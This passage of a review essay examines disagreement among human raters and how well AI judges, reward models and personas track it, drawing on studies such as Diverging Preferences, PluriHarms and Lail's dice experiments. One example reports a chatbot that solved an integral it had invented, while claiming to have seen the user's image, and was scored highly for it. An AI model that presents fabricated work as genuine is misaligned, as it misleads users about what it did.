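Suppose the models flag 15% of the whole collection. If they also flag 15% of the sample but people find only 12% of it ambiguous, the correction lowers the estimate for the collection to 12%. Because the sample is random, the estimated bounds are right on average even if the models' flags are poor, though better flags make the estimates more precise. The method therefore doesn't require the panel's vote shares to match people's.

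The researchers applied it to 4,525 passages about climate change from speeches at the United Nations. An earlier study had found that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other countries to present climate change as a security issue, and small island states were less likely. People reviewed 200 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. Treating the models' majority labels as correct gave much more precise estimates, but choosing other defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

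## Chatbot answers on which raters want different things

The coders of political texts shared a codebook, and clearer rules removed some of their disagreement. People who compare two chatbot answers often have no such rules, because they are asked which answer they prefer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how often these preferences conflict, why they conflict, and whether judges and reward models detect it. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and those scores serve as the reward when a chatbot is trained.

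### How often raters pick different winners

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair and judged one answer significantly better, slightly better, or tied with the other. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

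A pair counted as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater's preference was significant. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

A pair of answers can count as divided even when a large majority of people prefer the same one. If 90% of people prefer one answer and nobody is indifferent, there is a 34% chance that four randomly chosen raters won't all agree. A single careless vote can also make a pair count as divided.

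### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example of a request | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? | 38% | 44% |
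| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Write a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | Find a generator of a mathematical group | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | How may I physically discipline a pet? | 16% | 0% |
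| Refusal for lack of ability | Solve a sum written in garbled text | 4% | 4% |
| One answer helps, one refuses | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | Why are Latinos privileged? | 20% | 0% |

In the necklace example, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. The database request was unclear in a different way. One answer was written as a server introducing itself and describing its strengths, while the other imitated a command prompt waiting for input. Both are fair readings of the request, so asking the user a follow-up question could have settled which answer was better.

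Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. Their evidence for ruling out errors is weaker, because they inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers. None of their ten categories covers inattentive raters (the "mistakes" are in the chatbots' answers). If a rater had clicked at random on the necklace question, the pair would still look like a disagreement about length. Asking the same raters again, as described earlier, would help to distinguish preferences from errors.

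### Taste and moral conflict

Both datasets contain much more disagreement about taste than about morals. In HelpSteer2, length was a factor in 44% of the pairs that raters disagreed on. Only 4% of those pairs compared a helpful answer with a refusal, and none involved a refusal on safety grounds. Moral questions are more common in MultiPref, which includes requests from a dataset built to test whether chatbots are harmless, but many of its raters were comparing two refusals. They may have agreed that the chatbot shouldn't help and disagreed about whether it should lecture the user.

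A developer can resolve only some of these disagreements by adapting the chatbot to each user. This works for people who like short answers and people who like long ones. But someone who thinks that no chatbot should explain how to hit a pet will not be satisfied if it refuses only her. Results from these datasets therefore mostly concern disagreements that personal settings could resolve, and they may not carry over to disagreements about what a chatbot should do for everyone.

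### Judges name a winner anyway

The researchers gave the pairs to an AI judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a widely used chatbot test. The table shows how often the judge named a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Raters' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

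The judge could declare ties, and it did so more often when raters also saw a tie. But it named a winner about as often on pairs that strongly divided raters as on pairs they agreed on. Its verdicts were therefore somewhat informative about whether two answers were equally good, but told readers almost nothing about whether people disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a pair a tie when raters are divided. That is debatable when three out of four raters prefer the same answer, since a judge asked for the better answer can reasonably name the majority's choice. But it would be a mistake to treat a named winner as a sign that raters agree. Letting judges express doubt may help, since the models Zheng and colleagues tested chose "hard to say" more often when legal raters split. Repeated sampling seems less promising here, because the spread of judges' scores for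 HelpSteer2 pairs had little or no relation to human disagreement.

A judge that names a winner also favours some response policies over others. When raters were divided between an answer that helped and one that refused, the judge chose the helpful one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both answers were refusals, it chose the one that suggested professional help 77% of the time and the plain statement of inability 22% of the time. In a separate test on unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify.

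The bias was even stronger in WildBench, a test that uses real users' requests and AI judges. Zhang and colleagues used one of their own reward models to pick the 50 requests most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some chatbots helped and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the helpful answer every time. In another six, a chatbot asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different answer in five. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever a sizeable minority would want it to will therefore score lower for doing so.

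These 50 requests had no human votes, so the claim that people would disagree about them is only a prediction. Some of the refusals also had nothing to do with values. One user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. GPT-4 Turbo explained that it couldn't view images and got a score of 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the picture, solved an integral it had invented and got an 8. Few people would prefer the second answer if they knew the integral was invented, so this looks more like an error by the judge than a view that some people hold.

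### Why a small margin does not signal division

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The best-fitting reward gap is 0.41 if 60% of people prefer A and 2.94 if 95% do. In principle, then, a reward model that learns from every vote should produce small gaps on pairs that divide raters.

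Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama 3 8B and with two larger published ones. They used AUROC to measure how well a small gap identified divided pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing scores 0.5. All the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote.

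A small gap between a model's scores for two answers doesn't show that raters disagree, because the gap is also small when everyone finds the answers equally good. One model, trained to predict the average HelpSteer2 rating, had an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs with an agreed winner, 1.34 on pairs where raters had significant preferences in both directions, and 0.86 on agreed ties. A developer who looked for disagreement by picking the smallest gaps would tend to find agreed ties first.

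Even unlimited data could not fix this if each answer gets a single score. Suppose two raters strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. The average preference is zero, the same as if all four had declared a tie.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

The alternative is to treat an answer's reward as something that varies between people. For each answer, the model of Zhang and colleagues predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², and it assumes that people's rewards follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The difference between two answers then also follows a normal distribution:

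r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other, and the correlation ρ represents this. In training, the researchers set ρ to the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed cut-offs divide this distribution into regions, one for each possible vote. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters who give that vote. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares, the same measure of mismatch used for soft labels.

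Suppose two answers have equal means and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If both are 1, it predicts that 28% will declare a tie and 14% will have a significant preference in each direction. A standard reward model would give the same output in both cases.

The cut-offs are an important improvement on an earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learned only from which answer won. That method calculates the probability of a win as

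Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the means are equal, the result is 50% whatever the variances are, so an evenly divided pair teaches the model nothing about how much people differ. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time.

The newer model looks for division by subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means. A low result suggests that raters disagree about the pair.

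| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Full distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

*Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a rater preferred.*

The last model in the table predicts the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5, and it classifies an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. This model was used to select the WildBench requests.

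An AUROC of 0.615 is modest. Suppose 11% of pairs are strongly divided, as in MultiPref, and a developer flags the 10% that look most divided. If the scores of divided and other pairs form bell curves of equal width, about one in five flagged pairs would be divided, compared with one in nine picked at random. The developer would miss more than 80% of the divided pairs.

The advantage over standard models is also less clear than it looks in the table. Nvidia's Nemotron reward model scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so divided pairs tended to have larger gaps than the rest. Treating large gaps as the sign of disagreement would have given an AUROC of 0.600 without predicting any variance. The test set had 500 pairs, of which about 55 would be strongly divided, so the standard error is around 0.04 and the difference between 0.600 and 0.615 means little. Perhaps people disagree most often about answers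 that differ in obvious ways, such as length, and these differences also produce large gaps.

Division may still be predictable despite the low scores. The models were small, and with only three to five raters per pair, many of the "divided" and "agreed" labels must be wrong.

### Twenty-five ratings per answer

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected many more ratings per item. They mainly studied how similar different chatbots' answers are, but they also tested how well automatic scores match people's. They collected 25 human ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They then correlated the average human rating with the scores from AI judges (GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions) and six reward models.

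| Answers, selected by the entropy of people's ratings | Judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.287 | 0.292 |
| 90 most disputed | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| 60 most disputed | 0.276 | 0.175 |
| 30 most disputed | 0.070 | −0.073 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well where people disagree. But for the judges, almost all of the drop comes from the last 30 answers. A correlation based on 30 items has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so a correlation of 0.070 is not clearly different from one of 0.305.

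The result also depends on the definition of disagreement. When the researchers selected answers by Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, the judges' correlation was 0.316 on the 30 most disputed answers, slightly higher than on the full set. When they selected by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation was 0.378. The paper calls its findings consistent across methods, but this overstates the consistency on disputed answers.

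Part of the drop would occur even if the judges were equally good on every answer. When raters disagree more, their average is a noisier estimate of what people in general think. The most disputed answers also tend to have similar averages, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 must average close to 3. This narrower range lowers the correlation between the averages and any imperfect score.

Jiang and colleagues don't correct for either effect, but an example with assumed numbers shows their rough size. Suppose the true average ratings of all 750 answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 on a typical answer and 1.3 on a disputed one. With 25 ratings per answer, the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.305 only to about 0.29. If the disputed answers' true averages also have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the correlation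 falls to about 0.12. So noisier averages probably explain little of the drop, while the narrower range could explain most or all of it.

For pairs of answers, the narrower range follows from the definition itself. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for each answer and n is the total including ties, their measure of disagreement simplifies to

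½ × (1 − |n₁ − n₂| / n)

This measure of disagreement depends only on how far one answer leads the other, so it cannot distinguish divided raters from raters who agree on a tie. It is at its maximum when all 25 raters say that two answers are similar, and also when 12 prefer one answer, 12 prefer the other and one declares a tie. The reward models' margins have the same problem. One reward model's correlation with people fell from 0.40 on all pairs to 0.17 on the 65% that were most "disputed", but these were only the pairs with the smallest leads.

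In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-tested Jiang and colleagues' claims about the similarity of chatbots' answers. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. This is a weak baseline because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about oxygen. With a stricter baseline, the similarity was smaller but did not disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues did not re-examine the human ratings, but their general objection also applies to the rating experiment, which has no baseline showing how large a drop to expect from a judge that is equally accurate everywhere.

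### Moral dilemmas

Moral questions come closer to value conflict than questions of length and format do. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives a small example of how to tell such conflict from ambiguity. Three raters read 100 everyday dilemmas along with the consequences of each choice. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the person described would benefit (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.92) but much less on which action was preferable (about 0.32 to 0.36). They understood at least that part of the situation the same way and still wanted different outcomes. Three raters are too few to show how common this is.

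*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated AI judgments with people's on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas had an average of 32 human verdicts each. The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts per dilemma as there were human ones, at a temperature of 1, and measured the gap between the shares of human and AI verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable.

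The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, which were from OpenAI, and 0.22 for a panel combining all ten models. Where people split almost evenly, the gaps rose to about 0.34 and 0.30. A judge that always gave the same verdict would have a gap of at least 0.4 on these dilemmas, so the models' votes varied somewhat. But even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

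Russo and colleagues report that their dilemmas were spread almost evenly across the range from full agreement to a 50/50 split. If so, answering 50/50 every time would give an average gap of about 0.25. Overall, the best single models' average gap was no smaller than that, and the panel's was only slightly smaller.

The comparison has some flaws. The models judged a different text from the one people had read, because the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post to stop models from recalling the original threads. The commenters had also chosen which posts to answer. They read only one side of each story, so some may have disagreed because they guessed differently about the missing facts.

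The written reasons suggest that values also played a part. A classifier sorted the values they mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. If models weigh fewer considerations than people do in a dilemma, they will have fewer grounds to disagree.

Agreement on verdicts can hide differences in the reasons behind them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority of human raters on 88% to 89% of ethical judgments. But when people and models chose the moral principles behind their judgments, the leading models agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other, and much less with people. For questions about duties, the overlap between people and models was only 0.235, where 1 would mean identical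 choices. A panel of such models could therefore agree on both the verdict and the reasons when people agree only on the verdict.

A model's moral verdicts may vary because of how the question is asked. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models blame different people when a dilemma is told from another point of view, or when they must give the verdict before the explanation rather than after. These changes mostly affected cases that were already borderline for the model. This instability might help identify difficult dilemmas, but only if the cases that are borderline for models also divide people.

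### When researchers record raters' values

Unlike these dilemma studies, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked raters about their values directly. 100 Americans rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. They were divided, for example, over a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The raters also completed questionnaires on their life values, moral concerns and empathy, and gave their politics, education and other personal details.

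These traits explained surprisingly little of the variance in ratings. They accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, accounted for 27.3%. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and liberals tended to give lower ones. But knowing someone's politics and answers to a values questionnaire would only slightly help a developer predict what that person considers harmful.

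A person's earlier ratings were more useful. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to predict individual ratings on 50 requests and measured its errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.263 |
| The group's average ratings on 100 other requests | 0.254 |
| A written summary of the person's values, based on those requests | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings on those requests | 0.196 |

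GPT-5 did no better with the same personal ratings, at 0.195. Because the group's averages barely helped, much of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people, which careless clicking would not produce. This fits the 2025 competition, where raters' earlier labels were also more informative than their demographic details.

However, stable differences between raters aren't necessarily differences in values. Some people may give higher numbers to everything, and a model can learn that habit from their ratings without learning what they care about. The written summaries would probably miss this habit, which could be one reason they helped less. The experiment also measured how well a model predicts individuals when it has information about them. It did not test whether a judge without that information varies more on the requests that divide people with different values.

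## Weighted dice: separating a judge's ignorance from people's disagreement

A judge's prediction of a 50/50 split can reflect either real division or ignorance. The usual summary of its uncertainty, the entropy of the predicted proportions q, is the same for both:

H(q) = −Σ q_c ln q_c

For two labels at 50/50, the entropy is 0.69 whether the judge is unsure of the answer or people disagree about it. The difference matters for choosing which items need more human labels. It also matters for rewards, which a later section covers.

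*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proved that no other formula can solve this problem if it uses only the predicted proportions. The paper defines a model's ignorance as the KL divergence between the true proportions and the predicted ones. For a 50/50 prediction, this is zero if people really split evenly and 0.69 if they are unanimous. The prediction is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it alone is the same too. Vote shares from repeated runs have this weakness because they only estimate the model's own proportions.

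Polling several models doesn't remove the problem. The standard measure of a panel's ignorance is the entropy of its average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If one model is certain of "yes" and another is certain of "no", this measure is at its maximum, yet their 50/50 average may exactly match the split in public opinion. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes the related criticism that the measure captures divergence between predictions more than ignorance.

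Tomov and colleagues also tested these scores on factual questions. When each question had one right answer, the question with the higher entropy in Gemma 3 12B's sampled answers was the one the model knew less about in 91% of pairs. On two sets of questions that could have several right answers, this fell to 55% and 66% (guessing would give 50%). The accuracy of a score based on disagreement among three models fell from 85% to 51% and 58%. They estimated the true proportions of answers from how often Wikipedia mentioned each one, so the experiment provides little evidence about human opinion, although the proof applies there too.

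Telling the two cases apart therefore requires information from outside the prediction. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast for every X-ray in a group. Doctors may be evenly split on every scan, or they may all agree that half the scans call for a cast and half don't, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the two cases look the same. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

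### Counting a prediction as labels

To learn how far to trust a judge, Lail uses human labels a developer has already collected. The judge predicts what share of raters would choose each label. The method counts that prediction as a certain number of imaginary labels, or pseudo-labels, and then adds the real ones.

Suppose the judge predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for three labels and its prediction counts as five pseudo-labels, divided 3, 1.5 and 0.5. If ten raters then split 3, 5 and 2, the totals are 6, 6.5 and 2.5 out of 15, so the new estimate is (0.40, 0.43, 0.17). The second label is now slightly ahead of the first.

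The totals define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible split of opinion and becomes narrower as the totals grow. If m is the current estimate, p the unknown true split and y the next rater's label, the total entropy is

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

The first term averages the entropy of all the splits that are still possible, weighted by their probability. It estimates how much people disagree. The second term is the information that one more label would be expected to give about the split, and it estimates the judge's remaining ignorance. The formula produces these values for the example above and for two predictions of an even split:

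| Estimate | Total entropy | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), worth 5 labels | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| The same item after ten real labels | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 50/50, worth 2 labels | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50/50, worth 100 labels | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

*Rounded, so the parts may not add up exactly.*

In the first example, the ten labels more than halved the judge's ignorance but raised the total entropy, because they showed that people were more divided than the judge had predicted. A developer who sends the items with the highest entropy to human raters would now give this item a higher priority, even though another label would reduce the judge's ignorance by less than before.

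The number of pseudo-labels, λ, can differ between items. Lail models its logarithm as a weighted sum of features, such as how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence and how closely the item resembles labeled items. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the collected labels most probable. If raters often depart from the judge's predictions on unfamiliar items, for example, λ will be lower for such items, and the judge's predictions will count for less.

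The method never corrects a judge's prediction. It would give less weight to a judge that overuses "contradiction", as those in Kohli's panel did, but its estimates would still lean towards that label until real labels outweighed the judge's prediction.

### Five hundred dice

Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with different biases, because the true proportions of dice can be set exactly. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. A quarter of the descriptions contained no information about the bias, and the rest contained weak, directional or strong information. Between zero and ten actual rolls of each die then served as the real labels.

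The entropy of a die's true proportions represents human disagreement, and the error is the distance between the true proportions and the final estimate. The table shows rank correlations across the dice.

| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate followed its own target and was nearly unrelated to the other one. As expected, adding rolls lowered the average ignorance estimate from 0.190 to 0.052, while the disagreement estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892.

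The test was easier than most real uses would be, because Lail gave the fitting procedure the category of each description. The categories identified the dice the judge had little information about, which a developer would have to infer from weaker clues. Total entropy also correlated fairly well with error (0.57), because this judge predicted equal chances when it had no information. A die's results vary by chance, so the experiment can't show whether the method works on disagreements about values.

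The judge could also revise its own predictions after seeing the rolls. Lail writes that these revisions were worse than the formula's, but the judge's reported error is slightly lower (0.258, against 0.262 for the formula). The formula's advantage is that it estimates the judge's remaining ignorance.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies exactly known chances to more realistic text. In one of its three simulated settings, a memo describes a research paper but omits some of the facts that determine whether a journal accepts it. Because the setting is simulated, the researchers can still calculate the exact chance of acceptance. Of 16 models that each saw 25 examples with outcomes, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities in this setting, and Sonnet 5.5 did best in the other two. These memos would be a harder test of Lail's method than the dice, because no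 simple category reveals how much the model knows.

### Confidence that rises with error

Lail also asked the judge how confident it was in each prediction, from 0 to 100. Errors in the table are distribution distances on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.41 | 59.1 |
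| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

*Another table in the paper gives 0.34 for the directional error.*

The judge was most confident when it had no information and reported low confidence when its predictions were almost perfect. Across all the dice, higher confidence was weakly associated with larger errors (rank correlation 0.22). Choosing the dice the judge was least confident about for extra labels was no better than choosing at random.

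Most dice are fair, so a judge that knows nothing about a die has reason to predict equal chances confidently. Low confidence makes sense once the judge learns that the die is biased but not which way. The low confidence in the last row is harder to explain. Perhaps the judge thought it was being asked whether 100 rolls would match its prediction exactly, which is unlikely even for a die with known proportions.

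A misleading confidence score can still be useful if a developer learns how it relates to error. In Lail's simulations, the method worked about as well when high confidence consistently meant high error as when it meant low error, because the fitted weight changed sign. Most of the benefit disappeared when confidence was unrelated to error and nothing else showed how the judge's accuracy varied.

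In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did something similar with real moderation decisions, training a small model to predict a judge's mistakes from its token probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers, "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, they estimated the combined cost of mistakes and human review at $127 if moderators always trusted the judge, $132 with the best single uncertainty score and $38 with the trained model. Removing stated confidence from the trained model raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Results on videos were less consistent.

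Bachar and colleagues treat "inconclusive definition", which marks gaps in the moderation policy, as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. But an unclear policy could also divide human moderators, and collecting more of their labels would not make the policy clearer. In Lail's terms, much of that uncertainty would be disagreement between people rather than the judge's ignorance.

### A tie on sentence pairs

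The second experiment used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. The same judge predicted how the raters would divide. Its average error was 0.458, while two random halves of the raters' labels differed by 0.158. Halving 0.458 gives a total variation distance of 0.23, about the same as that of the small RoBERTa classifier after temperature scaling on the SNLI part alone. Yet the judge's stated confidence averaged 90, and neither that nor the entropy of its predictions predicted its error well.

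Lail started each pair with zero to ten of its labels, then compared rules for choosing which tenth of the pairs should get more. The table shows the total error the new labels removed across the 311 chosen pairs.

| Pairs chosen for labelling | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
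| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by the judge's ignorance removed about 0.05 of error per pair, 83% more than choosing by entropy, which removed about 0.03 and did no better than chance.

But labelling whichever pairs had the fewest labels worked almost as well as the full method. The difference was 0.7 (95% interval −6.3 to 7.1). The two performed similarly because the fitted trust was close to five pseudo-labels for nearly every pair. If every prediction counts as five labels, a pair with no real labels has a total of 5 and a pair with ten has a total of 15, so the number of real labels largely determines the ignorance estimate.

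The experiment therefore supports taking existing labels into account, which a developer can do by counting them. It is not evidence that the method can find items on which a judge is unusually ignorant, because the method found hardly any differences in ignorance between items. Lail acknowledges this and writes that no public dataset combines many labels per item with large differences in how familiar the items are to the judge.

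The 83% figure also warrants some caution because it was not the planned main result. The planned main comparison, between entropy and the expected gain from one more label, was inconclusive. The advantage of choosing pairs by the judge's ignorance was larger when a fifth of the pairs got new labels, but unclear when fewer than a tenth did.

### Asking for readings and ranges

Other researchers try to separate ambiguity from ignorance without human labels. One obstacle is that a model may settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports lower uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions than for questions the model answered wrongly. If a judge settles on one reading in this way, its sampled votes could be unanimous on a sentence that people read in two ways.

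Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, therefore ask a model to list a question's possible readings instead of answering it. For "When did the series The Office end?", it might list the American and British versions. The method groups readings that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy across the groups. Earlier methods also generated readings, but had the model answer each one and compared the answers. Comparing answers can hide ambiguity when the model gives the same guess for every reading, or exaggerate it when a slight change in wording changes the answer.

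In tests with six models, ambiguity estimates based on answers correlated with estimates of the model's ignorance, at up to about 0.5. Using readings alone usually weakened the correlation. It also identified ambiguous questions slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.633 across three of the models, compared with 0.609 for the best method based on answers. Counting readings would also miss value conflict, since people who disagree about "I hate boomers" may all understand it the same way. But this limitation might be useful, because an item that divides people despite having only one plausible reading is a good candidate for value conflict.

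A judge can also give a range instead of a single probability. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask the model for the lowest and highest defensible probability of each answer. A range of 0.45 to 0.55 suggests a well-supported even split, while a range of 0.1 to 0.9 suggests ignorance.

They tested this on puzzles where the model had to work out a rule for changing words, such as moving each letter one place along the alphabet. They added noise by randomly putting letters in lower case. As the noise increased, ordinary probability estimates became more uncertain, but the width of the ranges stayed nearly constant. As the number of examples grew, the ranges also followed the model's errors more closely than ordinary stated uncertainty did. This is more promising than Lail's single confidence score, but random changes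 to letter case are very different from disagreement between people.

### Signals of ambiguity inside the model

A model's internal activity may also contain information about ambiguity that doesn't show up in its answers. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open models while the models processed questions. The classifiers distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, and one to three neurons carried most of the signal. Changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B made it ask for clarification or decline to answer on about half the ambiguous questions it had previously answered directly.

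The clear questions were usually the ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as "in Russia" after "Who was the president in 1989?" The neurons might respond to missing details, or even to the length of a question, without representing its possible meanings. The signal appeared in the first few layers, which fits this simpler explanation. The classifiers recognised most ordinary trivia questions as clear, but those questions also tend to be full of details.

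In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared models' internal activity on ambiguous sentences with their activity on clear rewrites to find directions associated with ambiguity. Pushing a model's activity along these directions changed its judgments of ambiguity more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, though the effect was weak. They then fine-tuned models while discouraging changes outside these directions.

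On questions that could have several answers, this lowered Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and how often it was right) from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.127, and fine-tuning with random directions lowered it to 0.136, so most of the improvement did not depend on the ambiguity directions. Nikas and colleagues did not test whether these directions represent ambiguity itself or a related property such as difficulty or uncertainty.

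## Making a judge's spread match people's: personas, calibration and training

A judge's spread usually follows human disagreement only weakly, so researchers have tried to correct the spread. Their methods range from rewording the prompt, which needs no human labels, to retraining the judge on thousands of labelled items.

### Answering as different people

The cheapest method gives one model several personas (short descriptions of people) and has it label each item once as each persona. The share of personas that choose a label is the estimate of the share of people who would choose it.

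In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 13B a persona for each rater in two datasets that describe their raters. They then compared agreement among the personas with agreement among the people. In one dataset, six people labelled tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Three were Muslims or immigrants, and three were researchers with a Western background. In the other, eight raters labelled abuse in conversations with chatbots.

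| Krippendorff's alpha | Human raters | Personas, temperature 0 | Personas, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

At temperature 0, the personas agreed with each other far more than the people did. A higher temperature reduced their agreement, but the extra variation came from random sampling, not from differences between the personas.

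Sarumi and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict individual labels. For the human labels on the Brexit tweets, adding the rater's identity raised a classifier's F1 score from 68.6 to 77.6. For the personas' labels, adding the persona's identity lowered the score from 72.2 to 69.4, so it apparently did little to help predict the label.

Six of the eight personas for the chatbot conversations resembled none of the human raters. On the tweets, a male Muslim migrant persona's labels were closest to those of two raters with a Western background. The prompt may explain part of this mismatch, since a sample prompt in the paper asks whether a statement expresses hate "towards Brexit" rather than whether it is hate speech.

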